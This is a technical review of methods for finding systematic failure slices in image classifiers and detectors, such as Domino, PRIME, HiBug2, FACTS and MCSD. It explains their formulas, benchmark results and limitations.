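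The question reduces the uncertainty about whether the classifier will fail only slightly, from 0.89 bits to 0.85, and the classifier still recognises 58% of the purses with a weak buckle feature. Barlow's designers say the rules are meant to guide engineers, who might collect more pictures of plain purses, and not to predict individual failures.

Some other rules separated failures from successes much more clearly. The error rate on tiger cats rose from 0.50 to 0.88 when a feature for close-up faces was weak. Among images that the classifier called a Rhodesian ridgeback, a breed of dog, the error rate rose from 0.21 to 0.32 when a feature for dog collars was weak. When the team grouped images by true label, 59.6% of ImageNet's 1,000 classes had a leaf that met both thresholds with one question per tree, and 90.0% did with three levels of questions.

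These rates come from ImageNet's training images, because the validation set has only 50 images per class. The classifier learned from those training images, and Barlow used them to choose the feature and the cut-off, so the gap could differ on new photographs.

### Can people name the features?

A rule about "feature 1456" is useless until someone recognises that the feature responds to a buckle. To test this step, Singla and colleagues showed 1,200 feature visualisations to 312 crowd workers and collected 5,971 answers. For more than 800 features, the workers' average ratings for ease of description and for confidence were both above 3. Asked which view helped most, 43% chose the heatmaps, 18% the altered images and 32% both. Heatmaps are evidently used differently here than when explaining a prediction, since the worker sees several at once and has to say what one feature responds to.

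However, workers who found a feature easy to describe did not always describe it the same way. For one such feature, from the scuba-diver class, their short descriptions included "tube or human", "glowing faces" and "monkey-like". A developer who trusted any one of these could collect the wrong pictures.

In a second study, 14 machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft each spent an hour using Barlow to examine two classes. All could describe the features for at least one class, and ten could for both. The others had trouble when a feature combined two concepts, such as sky and wires, or when its strength didn't visibly match the picture. Several spotted suspicious cues, including a hair feature that helped the model recognise seat belts. Most said they would respond by collecting more data. But the first class always had features that crowd workers had rated easy, the study didn't compare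 Barlow with another tool, and nobody checked whether the proposed repairs would work.

### PRIME: attributes that already have names

A tagging model removes the naming problem, because it lists the contents of a picture in ordinary words. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2024), in *PRIME*, used one called the Recognize Anything Model to tag every image, then dropped the rare tags. For each class, PRIME tries every combination of up to four tags and keeps a combination if it meets three conditions:

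- At least s images have all the tags.
- The model's accuracy on those images is at least a percentage points below its accuracy on the class.
- Every tag is necessary. Removing any one of them must raise accuracy by at least 10 points for a pair of tags, 5 for three and 2.5 for four.

The last condition keeps irrelevant words out of the description. If a model fails on foxes at night, it will probably also fail on foxes at night near a tree, but "tree" adds nothing unless the tree makes failure more likely.

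On Living17, a set of 88,400 animal pictures in 17 classes, the team required at least 30 images and a drop of 30 points. The search took under five minutes and returned 132 failure modes, of which 36 had one tag, 68 had two, 24 had three and four had four. The model's accuracy on apes was 86.23% overall but 41.88% on pictures tagged "black", "hang" and "branch". The researchers then measured these tags on images that had played no part in the search:

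| Tags on unseen ape images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| black | 73.21% |
| hang | 70.09% |
| branch | 69.23% |
| hang, branch | 56.33% |
| hang, black | 56.25% |
| branch, black | 54.67% |
| hang, branch, black | 41.18% |

Each tag made the task harder, and a search limited to single tags would have missed the worst group. On unseen images, about 86% of the 132 failure modes still showed a drop of at least 25 points.

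Rezaei and colleagues argue for starting with words instead of embeddings. They used CLIP embeddings to measure distances between images from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits with 40 yes-or-no attributes. Two portraits that shared at least five attributes were further apart than a random pair 34% of the time. A group of images with similar embeddings may therefore have little in common that a person would mention.

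Tags can also be ambiguous. "White" may refer to the animal, the background or something else in the picture, and PRIME can't distinguish these cases. One failure mode it found was foxes in a zoo with something white, on which accuracy fell from 81.96% to 35.29%. A developer would have to look at the pictures to learn what was white.

### Too many combinations

PRIME can afford to try everything because it stops at four tags and starts with at most about 100 per class. In general, the number of possible rules grows very quickly. With n yes-or-no attributes, the number of conditions that use exactly k of them is

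C(n, k) × 2ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attributes and 2ᵏ counts the possible answers. The table applies this to 40 attributes, as in CelebA. The last column shows how quickly the images run out, assuming 10,000 images and unrelated attributes that are each present in a tenth of them.

| Attributes in the rule | Possible conditions | Images with all of them present |
|---|---|---|
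| 1 | 80 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 3,120 | 100 |
| 3 | 79,040 | 10 |
| 4 | 1,462,240 | 1 |

So a long rule takes a lot of computation to find and may rest on almost no evidence. A search over so many conditions will also turn up some where the model does badly just by chance.

A decision tree avoids most of this work by choosing one question at a time, but it can miss a combination of attributes that each seem harmless alone. Suppose a model does well on most night scenes and most rainy scenes but fails on rainy night scenes. If neither attribute is informative enough to be the first question, the tree never tests the pair.

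*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) searches more thoroughly by discarding combinations that are too rare. Adding a condition can raise or lower a model's accuracy, so good accuracy on "night" is no reason to skip "night and rain". But adding a condition can never increase the number of images, so if only eight photographs show night and snow, at most eight can show night, snow and a bridge. HiBug2 goes through single attributes first, then pairs, then triples. It drops any combination with fewer than ten images, along with every longer combination that contains it. It forms new candidates only by joining surviving combinations that differ in one attribute. Finally, it removes any slice on which the model does better than on a shorter version of the same rule.

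HiBug2's search ran about 115 times faster than brute force for three attributes and 510 times faster for four. It has to run only once per dataset, because the counts don't depend on the model. But it ignores all failures with fewer than ten examples in the test set, even dangerous ones.

### What thousands of slices are worth

HiBug2 gets its attributes from OpenAI's GPT language and vision models. Its predecessor, HiBug, mostly produced attributes of the main object, such as its colour. Chen and colleagues also ask for attributes of the background and of the whole image, such as clutter and sharpness. They show GPT pairs of images and ask what differs, and also ask which properties could make two classes hard to tell apart. GPT then assigns each image a value for every attribute. This step takes over 95% of the running time, or about half an hour for 10,000 images with 50 parallel requests.

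An attribute that seems irrelevant can matter. For photographs of bears, one attribute GPT suggested was whether a man-made object was present. The vision-language model BLIP tended to mistake black bears for sloth bears when the picture included a man-made object such as a zoo fence.

The number of failures found can be overwhelming, though. HiBug2 tested three classifiers on about 4,250 pictures of bears and counted a three-attribute slice as a failure if accuracy was at least 20 points below average. It found 1,086 such slices for a small network called ResNet18, 499 for CLIP and 384 for BLIP. It found 11,357 for the smallest of four models that estimate people's body positions.

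Many of these slices overlap, and Chen and colleagues tested whether they represent separate faults. ResNet18's accuracy on white, sitting teddy bears rose from 50.0% to 87.5% after further training on 20 such pictures. On slices that shared one of the two attributes, it rose from 84.0% to 86.2%, which suggests that these slices partly reflected the same weakness. On unrelated slices, it fell from 82.9% to 79.1%. This was a single trial, but it is a good reason not to count all 1,086 slices as separate faults.

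A larger experiment measured how much the slices help with choosing new training data. ResNet18's accuracy rose from 78.0% to 83.9% when its training set gained about 500 images from the slices on which it did worst. The same number of randomly chosen images raised it to 81.7%, and images chosen with the older HiBug raised it to 83.2%, so most of the improvement came from simply having more data. The choice of images mattered more for an object detector, whose standard score rose from 0.651 to 0.683 with HiBug2's images but only to 0.655 with random ones.

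### Correcting machine-made labels

Chen and colleagues argue that a few wrong labels will barely change a slice's average. That is reasonable if mistakes are rare, but they are common for some attributes. Gannamaneni and colleagues had people check CLIP's labels for pedestrians in street scenes, and found that CLIP recognised only 23% of the brightly dressed pedestrians in one dataset. In another dataset, 42% of the people it labelled "young" were young.

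The method takes its attributes from the system's operational design domain, the stated conditions under which the system is meant to work. For a pedestrian detector, the attributes might include age, clothing colour and whether something partly hides the person. A weakness expressed in these terms can go directly into a safety argument or a specification sheet. CLIP labels each image, or each cropped pedestrian, and people check 60 examples per attribute to estimate how often the labels are right.

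The method then estimates what the error rate would have been with correct labels. Let C mean that CLIP labelled an image "hat" and S that the image really shows a hat. Let p₁ be the share of "hat" labels that are correct and p₀ the share of "no hat" labels that are correct. The corrected error rate is

p(error | S) = [p₀ × p(error | C) − (1 − p₁) × p(error | not C)] / (p₁ + p₀ − 1)

Suppose that 60% of the "hat" labels and 95% of the "no hat" labels are correct, and that the model under test fails on 33% of the pictures labeled "hat" and 5% of those labeled "no hat". The corrected failure rate for pictures with hats is (0.95 × 0.33 − 0.40 × 0.05) / 0.55 = 0.53. The measured rate of 33% was too low because 40% of the pictures labeled "hat" had no hat. If hats are equally common under both labels, the denominator is zero and the labels carry no information, so the method discards slices that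 come close to this.

The formula assumes that CLIP's mistakes are unrelated to those of the model under test. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this isn't always true. A dark or blurred picture, for example, can cause both models to make mistakes. The full equation has extra terms for the dependence, but the method leaves them out because estimating them takes a lot of human labelling.

To rank the slices, it uses an existing search algorithm, SliceLine, which balances severity against size:

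score = α × (ē_S − ē_D) / ē_D − (1 − α) × (|D| − |S|) / |S|

Here ē_S and ē_D are the error rates on the slice and on the whole dataset, |S| and |D| are their sizes, and α is 0.95. In the bicycle example from the first section, the 100 night photographs have an error rate of 40%, compared with 5% overall, so they score 0.95 × 7 − 0.05 × 9 = 6.2. Five snowy night photographs that are all wrong would score 8.1, despite the penalty for small size. A separate minimum size, here one hundredth of the dataset, excludes such small groups.

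The researchers used CelebA's own labels to check the corrections. The model under test had to recognise a person in each of 202,599 portraits, and it failed on 5.6%. All seven top slices involved hats, probably because the model often classified the hat and answered "artifact". The table shows the error rates for three of them.

| Slice | With CLIP's labels | After correction | With CelebA's labels |
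|---|---|---|---|
| Hat, female | 38% | 61% | 69% |
| Hat, young | 34% | 54% | 50% |
| Hat, no beard | 33% | 69% | 51% |

All the uncorrected figures were too low. The corrected figures were close for two slices and far too high for the third. Gannamaneni and colleagues argue that overestimating a weakness is the safer mistake. The correction also removed a misleading top slice, people with hats and pale skin, which had come from CLIP's raw labels. CLIP is poor at judging pale skin.

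One test on a driving dataset applied the method to a pedestrian detector with an error rate of about 5.7%. One of the method's top five slices contained 14% of the pedestrians and had a corrected error rate of 22%. For this detector and a second street-scene model, the top slices repeatedly involved skin colour, clothing colour and partly hidden people.

### GH-ESD: rules about objects and their surroundings

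An object detector draws a box around each object it recognises, so it can detect one bicycle and miss another in the same photograph. It may miss a bicycle because of how the objects are arranged. The tags "bicycle", "person" and "partly hidden" don't specify whether the person is in front of the bicycle or behind it.

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces tags with short hypotheses, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A language model proposes some of these from general knowledge of what makes the task hard. For the others, a vision-language model describes regions of sample images, and a language model turns recurring details into hypotheses. The method was developed at Apple and was first called SliceLens.

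A vision-language model then looks at each marked object or error region and answers whether the hypothesis applies. GH-ESD uses the model's internal scores for "yes" and "no", written z, to calculate a degree of match between 0 and 1:

c = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

If the hypothesis describes a real weakness, errors should become more common as c rises. GH-ESD takes the objects with c above 0.5, sorts them by c and slides a window along the list. In each window it fits a straight line to error against c, and it accepts the hypothesis if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2. This is a weak test, because one steep stretch is enough even if the rest of the list shows no trend, and a window may hold as few as five objects. The researchers also tried a rank-correlation test that required statistical significance. It performed about as well, with a combined precision-and-recall score of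 0.78 compared with 0.77 for the slope test, and would be easier to defend.

To evaluate the method, three computer-vision researchers defined 21 kinds of failure for object detectors. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these and to 21 more for segmentation, the task of outlining objects. The main measure was precision at 10, the share of a discovered slice's ten top-ranked examples that belong to the true slice. GH-ESD scored 0.73, HiBug2 0.63, and an adapted version of the older HiBug 0.31. But for the top five examples, GH-ESD and HiBug2 scored nearly the same with the same language model, at 0.78 and 0.77. GH-ESD also produced far fewer slices, 102 compared with HiBug2's 3,666. A language model acting as judge matched 74% of GH-ESD's slices and 36% of HiBug2's to one of the defined failures.

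The benchmark is cleaner than real data because Zhang and colleagues replaced the detectors' predictions with the correct answers for every object outside the defined failures. The methods therefore never had to separate systematic failures from scattered mistakes.

The team also tried to repair a detector that often missed bicycles behind people. Its mean average precision on bicycles, a standard score out of 100, was 27.20. Further ordinary training on bicycle pictures raised it to 28.58, while training that gave extra weight to high-loss groups, including those defined by the discovered slice, raised it to 33.59. The weighted training also used a learning rate five times as high, which may explain part of the difference. On Waterbirds, a benchmark of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, GH-ESD's slices had hardly any advantage over Domino's. Accuracy on the worst group after repair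 was 90.4% with GH-ESD and 89.8% with Domino, and results varied by about two points between runs.

### Failures outside the vocabulary

All these methods can find a failure only if their vocabulary includes an attribute that identifies it. Gannamaneni and colleagues acknowledge that an operational design domain may leave out something important. They also restrict their street-scene tests to missed pedestrians, because explaining false alarms would require attributes for almost everything else that might appear in a street. Rezaei and colleagues point out that a general tagging model is poorly suited to specialised images. If the tagging model has no tag for a chest drain, PRIME cannot discover that a classifier misses collapsed lungs when no drain is present.

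Drawing hypotheses from the images helps fill gaps left by general knowledge. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, adding these hypotheses to those from general knowledge raised precision at 10 from 0.62 to 0.73. But they are still limited to what a vision-language model can detect and describe. A longer list of attributes also creates more combinations to search and more chances of finding a coincidental pattern.

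## How does clustering find failures without attribute labels?

Clustering methods search an embedding space for regions where the classifier makes many mistakes. A person or a vision-language model then works out what the images in each region have in common, so the methods don't need a list of attributes in advance.

Most of these methods follow the same recipe:

1. Run labelled images through the classifier and record its answers. These must be images it didn't train on, because a large network gets nearly all its training images right and leaves few errors to study.
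2. Turn each image into an embedding.
3. Look for groups of images that have similar embeddings and a high error rate.
4. Inspect the most typical images in each group, or match the group to a phrase.

The third step is the hard one because it must find groups of images that are both similar and often misclassified, and these aims compete. Clustering street photographs by similarity alone might produce groups of bridges and markets, whether or not the classifier has trouble with either. Sorting the photographs by error alone groups mistakes that may have nothing else in common. The methods differ mainly in how they balance similarity against error and in which model's embedding they use.

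### GEORGE and Spotlight

GEORGE, which Sohoni and colleagues published in 2020, clusters the images of each class separately. According to Eyuboglu and colleagues, it first compresses the embeddings with UMAP, which reduces long lists of numbers to short ones while keeping neighbours close together, and then looks for clusters. These may correspond to hidden subgroups, such as collapsed lungs with and without drains. A cluster with a high error rate is a candidate failure mode.

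One way to make such clustering sensitive to errors is to add the classifier's loss to each embedding as an extra number. The loss is high when the classifier gives the correct answer a low probability. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that this method often misses the failing groups, probably because the hundreds of other numbers in the embedding outweigh the loss.

Spotlight, which d'Eon and colleagues introduced in 2021, looks for high loss directly. It moves a soft, round region through the embedding space until the images inside have the highest possible average loss. If zᵢ is the embedding of image i, ℓᵢ its loss, μ the centre of the region and σ its width, Spotlight maximises

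Σᵢ kᵢℓᵢ / Σᵢ kᵢ, where kᵢ = exp(−‖zᵢ − μ‖² / 2σ²)

Images near the centre have weights close to 1, and distant images hardly count. Without a minimum size, the region would shrink around the single worst image, so the user sets one. The Spotlight paper recommends 2% of the images.

Loss measures how wrong an answer is but not in what way. A missed bicycle and a false alarm can have the same loss, so a region may contain both and be hard to describe.

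### How Domino forms its groups

Domino, by Eyuboglu and colleagues, extends Spotlight to account for the kind of mistake. It starts with CLIP embeddings, usually compressed to 128 numbers. It then fits a mixture model, which treats each image as coming from one of several slices. Each slice has its own typical embedding, a spread around it, a probability for each correct label and a probability for each prediction. Within a slice, the model treats the embedding, label and prediction as independent.

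Let Sⱼ mean that an image belongs to slice j, and let zᵢ, yᵢ and ŷᵢ be the embedding, correct label and prediction for image i. Domino chooses the slices that maximise the log-likelihood

L = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) × P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) × P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

The log-likelihood is high when every image fits at least one slice well. The exponent γ sets how much the label and prediction matter compared with the embedding. To maximize the log-likelihood, Domino calculates the probability that each image belongs to each slice, updates the slices to fit their probable members, and repeats both steps.

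Suppose the bicycle classifier misses a bicycle in one photograph, and that before considering the embedding or the error, the photograph is equally likely to belong to slice A or slice B. Its embedding fits slice A slightly better, but missed bicycles are much more common in slice B.

| | Slice A | Slice B |
|---|---|---|
| Density of this embedding | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Probability of this label and prediction | 0.1 | 0.6 |
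| Membership when γ = 0 | 60% | 40% |
| Membership when γ = 1 | 20% | 80% |

At γ = 0, only the embedding counts, so slice A gets 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20), or 60%. At γ = 1, the products are 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.03 and 0.20 × 0.6 = 0.12, so slice A gets 0.03 / 0.15, or 20%, and the photograph moves to the other slice, which contains similar mistakes.

Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10 in their experiments, which in this example would make slice B almost certain and the embedding irrelevant. Real embeddings carry much more weight, though, because the density of a 128-number embedding is the product of 128 densities. If each number fitted slice A just 10% better, the embedding would favour A by 1.1¹²⁸, or about 200,000 to 1. The label and prediction favour B by only 6 to 1 at γ = 1, but by 6¹⁰, or about 60 million to 1, at γ = 10. The team advises lowering γ if the slices look incoherent and raising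 it if the classifier does well on them.

A high γ also has a drawback, because it sorts images partly by whether the classifier got them wrong. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) give the example of a classifier that is right on 90% of images of zebras with people. If a discovery method returned only the other 10%, a developer could conclude that the classifier always fails on such images. The error rate within a discovered group is therefore a poor estimate of the error rate on all images that fit the group's description.

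Domino begins with groups that each contain mostly one kind of outcome, such as missed bicycles or false alarms. When the team tried starting from ordinary clusters of embeddings, the final slices mixed different outcomes. The model fits 25 slices, many of which contain mostly correct predictions, and then ranks them by the gap between their labels and predictions:

gap = Σ_c |p̂_c − p_c|

Here p_c is the probability of label c in the slice and p̂_c is the probability of that prediction. If 90% of a slice's photographs contain a bicycle but the classifier reports one in only 20%, the gap is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. A slice made up half of missed bicycles and half of false alarms would have a gap of zero, even though every prediction was wrong, so the ranking works only if the earlier steps have put the two kinds of error in different slices.

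Domino needs the classifier's answers but not its internal workings, so a customer could use it on a commercial model.

### How Domino names a slice

CLIP places text and images in the same space, so Domino can search for a phrase whose embedding points towards the slice. It averages the embeddings of the slice's images to get z̄_slice, giving more weight to those that clearly belong. It also averages the embeddings of all images in the slice's most common class to get z̄_class. For each candidate phrase with embedding t, it computes

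score = t · (z̄_slice − z̄_class)

and returns the phrase with the highest score.

Subtracting the class average removes what the slice shares with the rest of its class. In an embedding with just two numbers, one for "bicycle" and one for "night", the slice average might be (0.9, 0.6) and the class average (0.9, 0.1). Without the subtraction, "bicycle" would score 0.9 and "night" 0.6, so Domino would describe the failing bicycle photographs as "bicycle". With the subtraction, the scores become 0 and 0.5, so Domino would describe them as "night".

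The candidate phrases don't have to come from captions of the test images. For ImageNet, the team put each of the 10,000 most common words on English Wikipedia after "a photo of". For celebrity portraits, a language model filled in the blanks in about thirty templates, and the team kept the 10,000 most natural results. For chest X-rays, they used 159,830 physician reports. Domino always returns its best match, so it also gives a phrase for a slice that has no common attribute or whose attribute is missing from the list.

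### Jain and colleagues' failure directions

Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, look for patterns in an embedding space without clustering. For each class, they draw a flat boundary between the images that a classifier gets right and those it gets wrong. They use a linear support vector machine (SVM), a simple classifier designed to leave a wide margin on both sides of the boundary.

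Let zᵢ be an image's CLIP embedding, and let cᵢ be +1 if the original classifier got the image right and −1 if it got it wrong. The SVM finds the vector w and the number b that solve

min ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − cᵢ(w · zᵢ + b))

The first term favours a wide margin. The second penalises images on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, and C balances the two. The boundary is the set of points where w · z + b = 0, and w is perpendicular to it. Moving along w leads towards images the classifier handles well, and moving the opposite way leads towards failures.

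A single direction then has several uses:

- **Ranking.** The value w · z + b is lowest for the images that best fit the pattern of failure.
- **Captioning.** The method compares a plain caption with embedding r, such as "a photo of a cat", with more specific ones, such as "a photo of a white cat on the grass". For each specific caption with embedding c, it measures how far (c − r) / ‖c − r‖ points along w. The lowest score identifies the hard group.
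- **Generating images.** The method rotates the plain caption's embedding slightly away from w and passes the result to an image generator that accepts CLIP embeddings. In the team's tests, the original classifier did worse on these images than on ones generated from the plain caption.

The SVM's accuracy on images it wasn't trained on indicates how consistent the failure is, because scattered mistakes are hard to separate with a flat boundary. When Jain and colleagues planted increasingly strong spurious correlations in a training set, this accuracy rose.

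### Finding a group and repairing it

In that experiment, a network learned to classify celebrities as old or young. The main version of the training data had 24,812 images each of old men and young women, but only 6,203 each of old women and young men. The two rarer groups made up 33% of the images examined but 89% of those the SVMs flagged as likely errors. They made up a smaller share of the images selected using Domino or the network's own confidence.

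The researchers then retrained the network with double weight on the training images that the SVMs flagged. For comparison, they also doubled the weight of every image of an old woman or young man, using the dataset's own labels. The table shows the average accuracy over five runs.

| Training | Young men | Old women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.8% | 54.2% | 79.5% |
| Double weight on flagged images | 59.0% | 56.8% | 79.6% |
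| Double weight on the true rare groups | 60.0% | 56.9% | 79.7% |

The SVMs were nearly as useful as perfect labels, but neither helped much, so the main limitation here was in repairing the failures rather than finding them. The original network was over 90% accurate on young women and old men, and most of the gap between them and the other groups remained.

A test on CIFAR-100 used rare classes instead of a misleading cue. The team removed 75% of the images of one finer class in each of the 20 broad classes, such as beavers in aquatic mammals. Given captions for the five finer classes, the method picked the depleted one for 80% of the broad classes, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Adding 100 training images per broad class, chosen with the help of the SVMs, raised overall accuracy from 69.6% to 72.0%, compared with 71.2% for randomly chosen images. The benefit was larger on the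 depleted classes.

Jain and colleagues also looked for failures that nobody had planted. A network trained on a fifth of CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes, performed poorly on white cats on grass and on black dogs. The team used the captions of the hard groups to generate 100 images per class and retrained the network's last layer on them. This improved accuracy on the hard groups more than generic generated images did, but overall accuracy fell from 79.1% to 77.8%. The dataset has no label for white cats on grass, so the researchers measured the improvement on the photographs closest to the caption in CLIP's embedding space. The result relies on CLIP both to find the group and to decide which images belong to it.

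The method also found a pattern in CXR-14, the chest X-ray collection from the first section. Some of its X-rays are anterior-posterior, meaning the beam enters from the front. A beam from the back usually gives a clearer picture, but the patient has to be well enough to stand. Among patients without an effusion (fluid around the lungs), 38% of the images were anterior-posterior, compared with 55% of the network's false alarms and 60% of the images that the SVM flagged. By these figures, the false-alarm rate is about 18% on anterior-posterior images and 9% on the others. That difference is just short of the ten-point margin that Eyuboglu and colleagues use to define a failing slice.

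A flat boundary is less likely than a flexible cluster to fit a coincidence, but it finds only one failure mode per class. If a classifier fails on both very dark and very bright photographs, the failures may lie on opposite sides of the successes, and no flat boundary can then separate the failures from the successes. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that a class can have several failure modes and that Domino is better at telling them apart.

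Jain and colleagues also compared the two methods' captions. For errors on old faces, their method returned "a photo of a young woman who has an oval face", while Domino's suggestions included "a photo of carole lombard". They attribute Domino's narrow answer to its search for the phrase closest to a cluster's average. But the two methods chose from different lists, and Jain and colleagues built theirs from CelebA's attributes, so it contained no celebrities' names. Their caption was also wrong about age, since every face in that class was old.

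### PlaneSpot clusters in two dimensions

Plumb and colleagues' method, PlaneSpot, also uses clustering, but in a space with fewer dimensions. It takes the embeddings of one class from the classifier's next-to-last layer and uses a tool called scvis to compress each one to two numbers. PlaneSpot rescales these to lie between 0 and 1 and adds a third number, the classifier's confidence in the correct class multiplied by a weight w. It then clusters the points with an ordinary mixture model and chooses the number of clusters using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit but penalises extra clusters.

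Clustering is generally easier in fewer dimensions. Compression can also give information about errors more influence on the clusters, since confidence is now one of three numbers instead of one of several hundred. But compressing the rest to two numbers may lose the differences needed to identify a failure mode.

PlaneSpot ranks each cluster by its error rate multiplied by its number of errors, which favours clusters where both are high. In the bicycle example, the model makes 40 errors on the 100 night photographs, so they score 0.4 × 40 = 16. Five snowy night photographs that the model gets entirely wrong score 1 × 5 = 5, and the full set of 1,000 photographs scores 0.05 × 50 = 2.5.

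People can also explore a two-dimensional embedding as a map. Plumb and colleagues looked at such maps of several large datasets and could see failures that earlier studies had documented. Many appeared as small clumps or odd shapes that a standard clustering algorithm would be unlikely to return, so a person drawing the boundaries by hand might do better.

### FACTS makes the bias worse first

A large network can memorise the exceptions to a spurious correlation. For example, it may rely on the sky to recognise aeroplanes, yet still recognise the few training images of aeroplanes on the ground because it has seen each of them many times. Its behaviour on those images gives little sign of the shortcut. To deal with this, *FACTS* (Yenamandra, Ramesh et al., 2023) trains a second, deliberately biased network.

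They use heavy weight decay, which adds a penalty for large internal weights:

min over W of E[loss] + λ‖W‖

A large λ keeps the network from learning a complicated solution, so it tends to rely on the easiest cue, such as the background. The team tries several values of λ and keeps the one that makes the network's confidence in the correct answer vary most within each class. High variation suggests that the network gives confident correct answers on images that fit the shortcut and confident wrong answers on the exceptions. In one test, the gap in training accuracy between images that fitted the correlation and images that broke it was 0.1 percentage points for an ordinary network and 23 points for the biased one.

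FACTS then fits a separate mixture model to each class. The model resembles Domino's, but it replaces the label and prediction with the biased network's scores for all the classes. If bᵢ is the list of scores for image i, the log-likelihood is

L = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) × P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) × P(bᵢ | Sⱼ)^α

where zᵢ is the CLIP embedding and α has a role like that of γ. A list of scores carries more information than a single answer. It can show that the network nearly mistook a bird on water for something else, even if the final answer was right.

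Yenamandra and colleagues tested FACTS on photographs of six classes in six settings, such as grass, water and dim light. Each class usually appeared in one setting, which left five unusual settings per class to discover. When class and setting were most strongly correlated, FACTS had a precision at 10 of 0.62, compared with 0.27 for Domino and 0.19 for failure directions. Failure directions were at a disadvantage because they find only one group per class. On two simpler tests with at most one failing group per class, FACTS and Domino did equally well.

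The researchers also ran the clustering on different kinds of information:

| Information used for clustering | Precision at 10 |
|---|---|
| CLIP embeddings | 0.38 |
| CLIP embeddings and the predicted class | 0.38 |
| The biased network's scores | 0.58 |
| CLIP embeddings and the biased network's scores | 0.62 |

Most of the improvement came from the biased network, and CLIP added little. But precision at 10 is computed from only the best match for each true group, and FACTS fits 36 slices per class, so a high score could still leave a user with many irrelevant slices. Sorting the slices by accuracy largely solved this in the team's data.

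Unlike the other methods, FACTS reveals shortcuts that the training data encourages, so a developer still has to check whether the network they plan to release uses them. It also requires the training data and a new round of training. It is designed to find only spurious correlations, not groups that fail because of bad labels.

### Manifold compactness puts a number on coherence

These methods encourage coherence by grouping similar embeddings, but none measures it directly, and a person has to judge the result. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, AAAI 2026) proposes a coherence score that needs no attribute labels.

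They first link each image to its ten nearest neighbours in the embedding space. Let qᵢⱼ be 1 if image j is among the ten nearest neighbours of image i, and 0 otherwise. The manifold compactness of a slice S is

MC(S) = (1 / |S|) Σ qᵢⱼ, summed over all i and j in S

This is how many of an image's ten nearest neighbours are also in the slice, averaged over the images in the slice. It ranges from 0, when none of the neighbours are in the slice, to 10, when all of them are.

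The name comes from the idea that images occupy a thin, curved surface, or manifold, within the embedding space. Two points can be close in a straight line but far apart along the surface, as on neighbouring turns of a spiral. Chains of nearest neighbours follow the surface. Yu and colleagues compared compactness with variance, which uses straight-line distances. Portraits of blond men had a higher variance than portraits of all blond people (39.6 compared with 36.2), although they have more in common. By contrast, in their tests on celebrity portraits, compactness always rose when they narrowed a slice by adding an attribute.

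Their discovery method, MCSD, looks for a slice with both high loss and high compactness. It gives each image a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and solves

max Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ, where Σᵢ wᵢ ≤ αn

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on image i, n is the number of images, α caps the size of the slice, and λ is the weight on coherence. Suppose the slice can hold two images and λ = 1. Images A and B have losses of 3 and 2.5 but aren't neighbours, so they score 5.5. Images C and D each have a loss of 2 and are neighbours, so they score 4 for loss plus 2 for coherence, a total of 6, and the method picks them over A and B.

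The formula also separates the slice from other images without an extra term, because every image has exactly ten links to neighbours, so each link that stays inside the slice means one fewer leaving it.

### What MCSD finds

On a network that detects blond hair, MCSD found a slice with an accuracy of 33.8%, compared with 76.4% for all blond people. The displayed sample of images from that slice shows only men. Domino's slice had almost the same accuracy, 34.6%, but mixed men and women. MCSD's slice scored 8.09 for compactness and Domino's scored 6.07, but MCSD was bound to do well because it optimises compactness. Better evidence comes from the benchmark that Eyuboglu and colleagues built with known failing groups. MCSD's precision at 10 there was 47% to 61%, depending on the type of failure, and Domino's was 36% to 53%.

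MCSD needs only a loss for each image, so it also works on object detectors. On a collection of driving scenes, a detector's average precision for pedestrians was 71.4% overall and 53.8% on the slice MCSD found. The displayed images from that slice were all taken at night. The images with the highest losses, by contrast, had no obvious common feature.

The longer version of the paper, *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025), tests whether such findings help with data collection. The researchers retrained the hair-colour network with extra images of the kinds that MCSD had identified. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 37.8% to 59.8%, compared with 42.4% when they added the same number of random images. However, they selected the extra blond men using the dataset's labels for sex and hair colour, so any method that led them to blond men would have produced the same benefit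 from those images. The experiment is good evidence that a correct description is valuable, but it doesn't show that MCSD is better than Domino.

The slice's accuracy depends heavily on how many images the user lets the method select. For blond people, it was 19.2% when the method could select 1% of the images, 33.8% at 5% and 67.7% at 30%. The team chose the size from experience and leaves a better rule to future work. MCSD is also slower than Domino, although it took 39 seconds on 3,056 images. It finds one slice at a time, so the user has to remove that slice's images and run it again to find the next.

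### Whose embedding should the method use?

Images of a failure can form a cluster only if the embedding places them close together. A classifier's own embedding should capture the cues it relies on, since a network that uses chest drains to classify X-rays has to represent them somehow. The embedding of an outside model such as CLIP isn't shaped by what the classifier relies on, but it is more likely to reflect differences that people have words for.

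Experiments by Eyuboglu and colleagues fit this account. They ran Domino's clustering on different embeddings of everyday photographs, and precision at 10 was nearly 15 percentage points higher with CLIP's embedding than with the classifier's own. The gap was much smaller when the failures came from a spurious correlation. On chest X-rays, the classifier's own embedding did worst on rare and mislabelled groups but was competitive on correlations. Its weakness on rare groups makes sense, because a network that has seen few dolphins, for example, may never have learned what distinguishes them from other marine mammals.

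The classifier's own embedding also works poorly when the classifier has memorised its training data. Jain and colleagues found that failure directions in that space gave almost the same ranking as the classifier's confidence. Because the network had fitted its training data perfectly, the SVM predicted that every training image was classified correctly, including those from the rare groups.

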